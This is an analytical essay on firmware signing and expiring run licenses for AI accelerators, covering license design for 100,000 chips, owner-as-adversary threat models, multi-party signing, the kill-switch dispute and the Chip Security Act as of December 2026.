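Suppose an accelerator runs version 4 of its firmware, and the chipmaker discovers a flaw that lets the owner remove a restriction on the chip's use. The chipmaker fixes the flaw in version 5, raises the ratchet in the new version, and stops signing version 4. As on a phone, none of this affects an owner who installs nothing, so the accelerator can keep running version 4 until it wears out.

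Apple can tolerate phones that stay on old firmware because most owners eventually want new features, and because an outdated phone mainly endangers its own user. The owner of an AI chip may have no reason to update. To stop the chip from running an old version, such as version 4, the authority needs to issue licenses that expire and specify the firmware version. Once it stops issuing licenses for version 4, the chip works only until its last license expires. The owner must then install version 5 to get a new license.

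Neither of Petrie's licenses specifies a firmware version, but a designer could add a field for it. Hardware, or an earlier boot stage that the flaw doesn't affect, has to check that field. If version 4 checks it, an owner who uses the flaw to take control of version 4 can skip the check.

Hardware blocks cannot detect which firmware the chip is running, but attestation could report it. The authorizer would require a fresh attestation report with every request and issue a license only if the report showed version 5. On the H100, the key that signs the report depends on the firmware's hash, so a chip running version 4 should not be able to sign as if it ran version 5. An owner might get a license under version 5 and then switch back to version 4. With Petrie's security blocks, the restart needed to switch would reset the allowance to zero. The licenses in Petrie's earlier design remain in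 memory after a restart, so they would have to specify the firmware version.

A run license also limits what an owner gains by defeating the installation check once. If an owner manages to install version 4 on an iPhone, the phone keeps running it indefinitely. On an accelerator with a run license, the owner would have to defeat the check again at every renewal.

When a license server fails, accelerators stop working as their allowances run out, whereas phones keep running without Apple's server. An attack on the license server could also do far more damage than one on Apple's. Someone who blocked it could prevent a whole company's chips from working, and someone who stole its key could authorize chips that the regulator had refused.

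Petrie's licenses also expire after a certain number of cycles rather than on a date, so an unused license for version 4 could still work after the chip had spent years in storage. An expiry date would prevent this only if the chip had a trustworthy clock that ran even in storage. A nonce avoids the problem because the authorizer decides on each request when it is made.

### A design for 100,000 accelerators

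A hypothetical company runs 100,000 accelerators continuously. Of these, 80,000 have a network connection to the license server. The other 20,000 are in an air-gapped data center, which has no connection to outside networks.

At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 gigahertz, Petrie's example license of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

This is a reasonable assumption for an H100. Nvidia lists speeds from 1.08 to 1.785 gigahertz for the NVL card, so the license would last 10.7 days at the lowest speed and 6.5 days at the highest. If a license lasts 6.8 days, each chip needs about 54 a year, and the whole company needs about 5.4 million. That averages one license every six seconds, which a single signing machine can easily handle.

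Storing used license numbers is harder. If the chip has 200 spare fuse bits and sets one for each license, it runs out after 200 × 6.8 days, or 3.7 years. Restarts shorten this, because the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. A chip that restarts every 15 days uses three licenses in each period, though its work alone would need 2.2. Its fuses would last 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. Once the fuses run out, the chip could not accept another license, even though the hardware would still work.

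A different allowance changes both figures:

| Cycles per license | Duration at 1.7 GHz | Licenses per year for 100,000 chips | Time until 200 fuse bits run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 day | 36.5 million | 200 days |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.8 days | 5.4 million | 3.7 years |
| 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 30 days | 1.2 million | 16.4 years |

A withdrawn firmware version can also keep running for the full duration of a license if the chip has just started that license and has no others saved. A regulator who wanted to stop chips within a day would need daily licenses, which would use up the fuses in less than seven months. Nonces are therefore better for the 80,000 connected chips, which can contact the server whenever they need to. Nonces use no fuses and cannot be stockpiled.

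These chips should renew before their allowance runs out. If they renewed only when it ran out, a one-day server outage would stop about 15 percent of them, and a large training run that needs every chip might stop as soon as one did. If each chip renewed when half of its allowance remained, no chips would stop during an outage of up to 3.4 days. However, a chip that had just renewed would have one and a half licenses' worth of cycles, so a withdrawn version could keep running for up to 10.2 days.

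#### The air-gapped chips

For air-gapped chips, Petrie suggests that the owner collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator by email or through a website. The regulator then issues the licenses, which someone can carry into the data center on a storage device. Because device IDs do not change, no further information has to leave the data center unless the regulator also requires attestation reports.

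A nonce would require an outward transfer for every license. With one 32-byte nonce per chip, the 20,000 chips would send out 640 kilobytes each time. Petrie's security blocks produce about 10 kilobytes per chip, or 200 megabytes in total. He acknowledges that this could raise concerns about leaks. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so guards inspecting the transfer could not tell whether it also contained secrets, such as part of an AI model.

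Some owners will consider this a serious objection. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose physical limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold a company's most sensitive models in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states. Even a small regular transfer would need an exception or careful inspection. A nonce also causes a practical problem if a chip restarts while the courier is on the way, because the chip generates a new nonce and the license the courier brings back is useless.

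Numbered licenses suit these 20,000 chips better. Each license should carry a 30-day allowance, to save fuses and reduce trips. The regulator would have to accept that a withdrawn version could run on these chips for a month, or longer if the owner had saved licenses. It could compensate with inspections, since it knows where the chips are supposed to be. Petrie recommends unannounced visits to look for tampering and missing chips.

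#### An emergency update

Suppose the chipmaker finds a dangerous flaw in version 4 and wants all 100,000 chips on version 5 within an hour. That requires about 28 installations a second (100,000 / 3,600). If each chip needs one signature to install the new version and another to start a new run license, the server has to make about 56 signatures a second. One machine that can make 1,000 a second can handle this easily, even if most requests arrive in the first few minutes. The 20,000 air-gapped chips would miss the deadline unless someone had already carried in the new firmware and approvals.

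If each chip has 1,000 security blocks and each block needs its own signature, the run licenses alone would require about 27,800 signatures a second, or 28 machines. Apple replaced 17 signatures with one ticket, and the authorizer could similarly sign a single list of all the nonces from one chip. Each block would then check that its own nonce was on the list. This would require some additional circuitry in the blocks, but it would cut the signing load by a factor of 1,000.

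Fast signing helps only owners who want to update. An owner who refuses can keep running version 4 until the allowance and any saved licenses run out. In an emergency, the one-hour update therefore applies to willing owners and the 10-day limit to those who refuse. A regulator worried about owners who refuse has to choose the license period before the emergency begins.

### When the owner is the adversary

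Apple's security guide mainly describes attacks on a phone's user by someone who may have one stolen device. An owner trying to evade an AI chip license has thousands of chips and can open them, ruin some for practice, and keep trying for as long as the chips remain useful.

In his 2025 paper, Petrie mainly wants to defend against a secret private project with about a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise. More ambitiously, he aims to resist a state that openly tries to unlock chips it possesses and may have insiders among the people who design or make them. His goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so an attack that unlocks a few would not defeat it.

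The cost of an attack depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip. A flaw in the firmware or boot ROM may be expensive to find, but anyone who has found it can use it on every identical chip for almost nothing. A physical attack usually takes work on each chip. If each chip took a technician one day, unlocking 100,000 chips would occupy 400 technicians for a year of 250 working days. That would deter most companies but probably not a state, since a budget of a billion dollars would allow $10,000 per chip.

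Current chips are not designed to stop such an owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's confidential computing addresses software rollback and basic physical attacks, among other threats, but not sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone who disturbs a chip at the right moment during startup may get it to accept unsigned firmware. Petrie acknowledged in 2024 that a license enforced by firmware would have the same weakness, but he thought such attacks might still be too expensive and unreliable to use on thousands of chips.

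With security blocks, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie recommends placing the security circuits right next to the chip's other circuits, to make physical changes riskier. Against physical tampering, a thousand blocks can provide far more protection than one. But if all the blocks have the same design mistake, or trust the same stolen signing key, an attacker can use that one weakness to defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggests using several block designs on each chip, including some that rely on different kinds of cryptography or on none, and giving different batches of chips different authorization keys.

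The owner's interests also determine how much help the regulator can expect. Thiergart and colleagues also consider adversaries with budgets of up to a billion dollars, but these are mostly outsiders or disloyal employees trying to steal or sabotage a company's AI models. The company wants its accelerators to run only authorized code, and under the draft standard it tests a sample before accepting delivery to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware. Under a run license, the owner may instead want to find a chip that accepts unsigned firmware, so the regulator would need its own tests, or testers whom the owner does not control.

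Petrie and Aarne propose a separate processor that monitors the accelerator, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough if inspectors visit and the owner fears discovery. If the owner no longer cares about discovery, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can get past the controls. The monitoring processor could be added to existing accelerators, but an attacker may find it easier to disconnect than circuits inside the chip.

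Building the controls into new chips takes longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add them to all leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that states relying on security features inside AI chips might have to replace insecure chips.

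A firmware license could arrive sooner, but chips already sold would not have it until their owners installed the update, and owners who want to avoid licensing could refuse it just as they could refuse version 5. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law or make it a condition for buying more chips, and that chipmakers make it a condition of the warranty. These measures work only on owners whom a government can reach or who still need something from the chipmaker.

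## Who would decide which AI chip firmware may be installed or run

Apple writes its firmware, runs the signing server and decides which versions the server approves. For AI chips, different organizations could do these jobs. The chipmaker would almost certainly still write the firmware, since nobody else knows the hardware well enough, but a regulator could decide which versions to approve and a third organization could hold the signing key. The key holder would ultimately control which firmware runs, because the chip can check the signature but not whether the regulator approved the firmware.

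Giving someone the power to refuse run licenses requires much more trust than letting them refuse installations, because a chip without a license stops working.

### Four possible holders

The manufacturer is the obvious candidate, since Nvidia already signs the firmware for its GPUs. If each chip needed its own approval, the manufacturer could refuse a firmware version to every customer or to just one. Its home government could order it to stop approving firmware for a rival country's chips, or to approve special firmware for a single chip. Per-chip signatures would make the second order easier to hide, because no other customer would receive the special firmware.

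A national regulator could refuse to authorize firmware for owners who break export rules, while a manufacturer may have commercial reasons to overlook violations. But the regulator could not write a fix for a flaw, and a slow review would leave chips vulnerable. Foreign buyers would have to trust the regulating country's current government and every later one.

An owner who holds the key can refuse unwanted updates and lock out thieves. But the owner can also approve whatever they like, as on a Mac, so this arrangement gives outsiders no control.

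The fourth possibility is for several parties to sign together.

| Holder | What it could refuse | Who would have to trust it | If someone coerces it | If it goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Any version, chip or customer | All its customers and their governments | It cuts off a customer or approves special firmware | No installations; with run licenses, all its chips eventually stop |
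| National regulator | Owners or firmware that break its rules | Chipmakers and foreign buyers | It stops lawful users or approves banned ones | The same, for every chipmaker it covers |
| Several signers | Whatever enough of them oppose | Everyone affected, but no one signer needs full trust | Nothing, unless enough signers give in | Nothing, while enough signers remain |
| Owner | Updates, and use by thieves | Anyone relying on the owner's restraint | The attacker controls that owner's chips | Only that owner's chips stop |

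### Requiring several signatures

The simplest way to share authority is to store n public keys in the chip and have it accept firmware only if it has valid signatures from at least k of their holders. A threshold signature does the same with one public key. Each party holds a share of the private key, and any k of them can jointly produce an ordinary signature without anyone ever having the whole key.

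In principle, a threshold signature could work on chips already in use, because they would check it like any other signature. But the manufacturer has had the whole private key for those chips from the start and cannot prove that it destroyed every copy. Shared authority is credible only if the parties generate the key together before the chips are made.

If each signer has a probability p of approving something it shouldn't, because of coercion or theft, and the signers fail independently, the chance of a wrongful approval is

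P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. The table assumes that p is 5 percent and that each signer is offline 1 percent of the time.

| Signatures required | Chance of a wrongful approval | Time when nobody can get an approval | Refusals needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 2 |
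| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 4.9% | 1 |

Requiring approval from three of five signers looks better in every respect than relying on a single signer, if the five are independent. Real signers are less independent, since they may be allies, use the same software or rely on the same manufacturer's account of what an update does.

The last column matters most for run licenses. If all five signers have to agree to each renewal, any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing, even though the same rule seems cautious for firmware.

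A designer can set different thresholds for approving new firmware and renewing licenses. Suppose new firmware needs four signatures of five, while a license renewal needs two. Two signers can then block a change to the rules, but four have to refuse a renewal before any chip stops. But two signers can also keep a chip running when the other three want it stopped, which would be a serious weakness in an emergency.

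### What the control would be for

The fullest proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It calls for a security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating license, the chip had a current one. Owners would have to install the fix for a known flaw to keep using their chips, which Apple has never been able to require through its signing server.

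The main purpose of licensing AI chips is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. If an owner was found to have acquired chips illegally, the license issuer could stop renewing the licenses for them. CNAS argues that this would let the government target particular users instead of restricting sales to whole countries, as it has to do now at some cost to American firms.

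Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who once designed computer chips, had a similar idea. In 2025 he told Reuters that he would propose rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting. He feared that the Chinese military would use large numbers of smuggled chips to design weapons.

Run licenses would also make stolen chips less valuable, since the chips would stop working when their allowance ran out. A data center could license its own chips from its own server, without a regulator or even the manufacturer. A thief would have to defeat the license check on each chip.

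An emergency halt is harder to arrange without an outside authority. If a government decided that some AI training was too dangerous to continue, it could have the license holder stop all renewals for the chips involved. The chips would stop when their licenses expired, which could take up to 10 days in the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators. CNAS points out that governments could require such mechanisms in new chips and leave them idle until a threat appeared.

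CNAS gives the power to renew licenses to "the manufacturer (or a regulator)", which leaves open the question that most worries the chips' buyers.

### The dispute over kill switches

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia opposes any built-in means of disabling a GPU, arguing that hackers could take control of it and shut down equipment everywhere. The company compares such a GPU to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

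CNAS had already answered the part of this objection that calls licensing a backdoor. Its licenses would need no secret access or hidden monitoring, because the owner would know about the license and its terms. But even an openly announced license server is a single point of failure. Requiring several signatures would make the server harder to misuse, and storing a reserve of licenses would make an outage less damaging.

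Nvidia's signing key is already a single point of failure, though a milder one. Someone who stole it could sign firmware that disables GPUs, but would still have to get that firmware onto them, and owners can decline an update. Under CNAS's proposal, owners could not decline for long, so a stolen key would be much more dangerous. This seems to me the strongest part of Nvidia's case, and it applies even more to forced updates than to licenses.

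Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could decrypt messages using stored copies of the keys, and researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip. A license server doesn't need a key to anyone's data. But someone who can force a firmware update could include code that copies data, so the comparison is fair for updates that an owner can neither inspect nor refuse.

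Supporters of kill switches sometimes point to the phone features that locate or erase a lost device. Nvidia replies that those features are optional and controlled by the user. Apple's signing server is a closer precedent because owners can't opt out of it, and CNAS cites the iPhone's control over which applications people can install. But when Apple stops signing a firmware version, phones already running it keep working. Apple's signing system is therefore a much better precedent for controlling which firmware can be installed on a chip than for controlling whether the chip can run.

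A shutdown could also disable machines it wasn't meant to affect. Nvidia lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its GPUs. CNAS would limit the controls mainly to specialized data center chips. That would spare a GPU inside a scanner, but a hospital that rents computing from a data center could still lose it.

Foreign buyers worry that the United States could cut them off after they had built their industries on its chips. Nvidia warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Supporters of on-chip controls answer that secure chips would let the United States export more freely, and CNAS suggests easing some restrictions for firms that build the controls in. But a later U.S. government could change the terms after a buyer had accepted them. Giving the buyer's country a share of the signing authority would help if the United States could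 not block renewals on its own.

The controls also might not work, since today's chips are not built to resist tampering by a well-funded owner. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protections, and suggests a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips. If determined smugglers could still defeat the check, honest owners would bear most of the risk of an outage or a political cutoff.

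### Where law and practice stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on the subject, concerns the location of chips. A House committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this greatly improved the act's chances, but Congress still had to pass the package.

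The bill would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. A version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), allows a broad choice of methods: on-site audits, statements from trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for, and location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place. These provisions do not require anyone to approve firmware.

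Under the same text, nothing in the section directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank, described an earlier draft as prohibiting features that disable chips without due process. The June wording is weaker because it does not expressly ban such features.

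A later provision of the bill could still lead to firmware approval. Within two years of enactment, the department would have to study improvements, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorized use, and it could then require some of them. A rule against old firmware might qualify, because an owner could otherwise remove a location check by installing an older version that lacks it. Under the June deadlines, the first requirements would take effect about a year after enactment, and improved ones might take four years. The bill also exempts chips inside the United States, so it could not support a halt to AI training there.

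The industry disputed whether even location checks were practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

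Nvidia then acted ahead of the law, announcing on November 30 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, so that they could show US auditors which chips they had and where. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

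The customer installs a program that collects data from the servers and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the program can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. Attestation may help reveal altered firmware, but it doesn't let Nvidia approve or refuse an installation. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* notes that the software cannot disable a GPU either. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

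China had objected well before any of these requirements existed. In summer 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator attributed its claims of location tracking and remote shutdown to US AI experts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Nvidia published its denial in English and Chinese. In the quoted complaint, the regulator did not mention who signs the firmware, although the signing key would let Nvidia add such functions later.

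| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Checks location | Approves firmware | Can stop a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defense bill, not yet law | Yes, or audits and inventories | No | Not required |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia has announced a requirement for some foreign cloud companies | Yes | No, but can check integrity on newer chips | No |
| Foster's next bill | Planned for 2027 | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, if the chip has no valid license |

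Foster's planned bill comes closest to a run license. According to Infobae, it would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. Foster has not yet published text specifying who would issue the licenses or whether they would depend on the firmware version.

### Firmware under an international agreement

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of AI training runs, and firmware on every large accelerator counts the computation. A company in state A designs the chips and signs their firmware. It could later sign an update that makes the chips in A undercount, or one that disables the chips in B. Even if state B had inspected the original firmware thoroughly, that inspection would not protect it from either update.

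The agreement therefore has to cover every later update as well. One way to do so would be:

1. The company gives both states the source code of the update and exact instructions for turning it into firmware.
2. Each state builds the firmware on its own computers. If the build process is fully repeatable, both get the same file and therefore the same hash.
3. Each state examines the changes and signs the hash if it accepts them.
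4. Both states record the hash in a shared log, and the chips accept only firmware that carries both signatures.
5. Inspectors later send a fresh nonce to a sample of chips and compare the firmware hashes in their attestation reports with the log.

The log prevents the company from secretly approving special firmware for a few chips, as long as the chips require the second signature. If they check only the company's signature, inspectors can use the log to detect a secret update only if they happen to sample a chip that runs it.

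A dishonest manufacturer could also undermine attestation by certifying a key that it keeps on an ordinary computer and using it to sign false reports. State B would therefore have to take part in certifying the keys at the factory, or test chips in ways that don't depend on their reports. It would also need to check the boot ROM for a hidden key or a way around the second signature, probably by taking apart randomly chosen chips.

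Inspectors also need to know which chips exist. CNAS calls for a system to track who owns data center chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the bill should require the location records that it only permits, partly because they could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill's audits are only "periodic", since an owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips beforehand.

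Urgent security fixes pose the hardest problem for joint signing. When the company shows B the fix for a dangerous flaw, B learns how to attack every chip in A that has not yet installed it. Delaying its signature gives B more time to attack. The states could let the company approve an emergency fix alone for, say, 14 days, after which the chips would need B's signature to keep running it. A could still misuse the exception during those 14 days, so inspectors would have to examine every use of it.

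State B also has to secure its share of the authority before the chips are made. CNAS notes that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would have to agree to build such mechanisms in. China is not among the allies CNAS names, and would have little reason to trust chips whose signing keys those countries had chosen without it.
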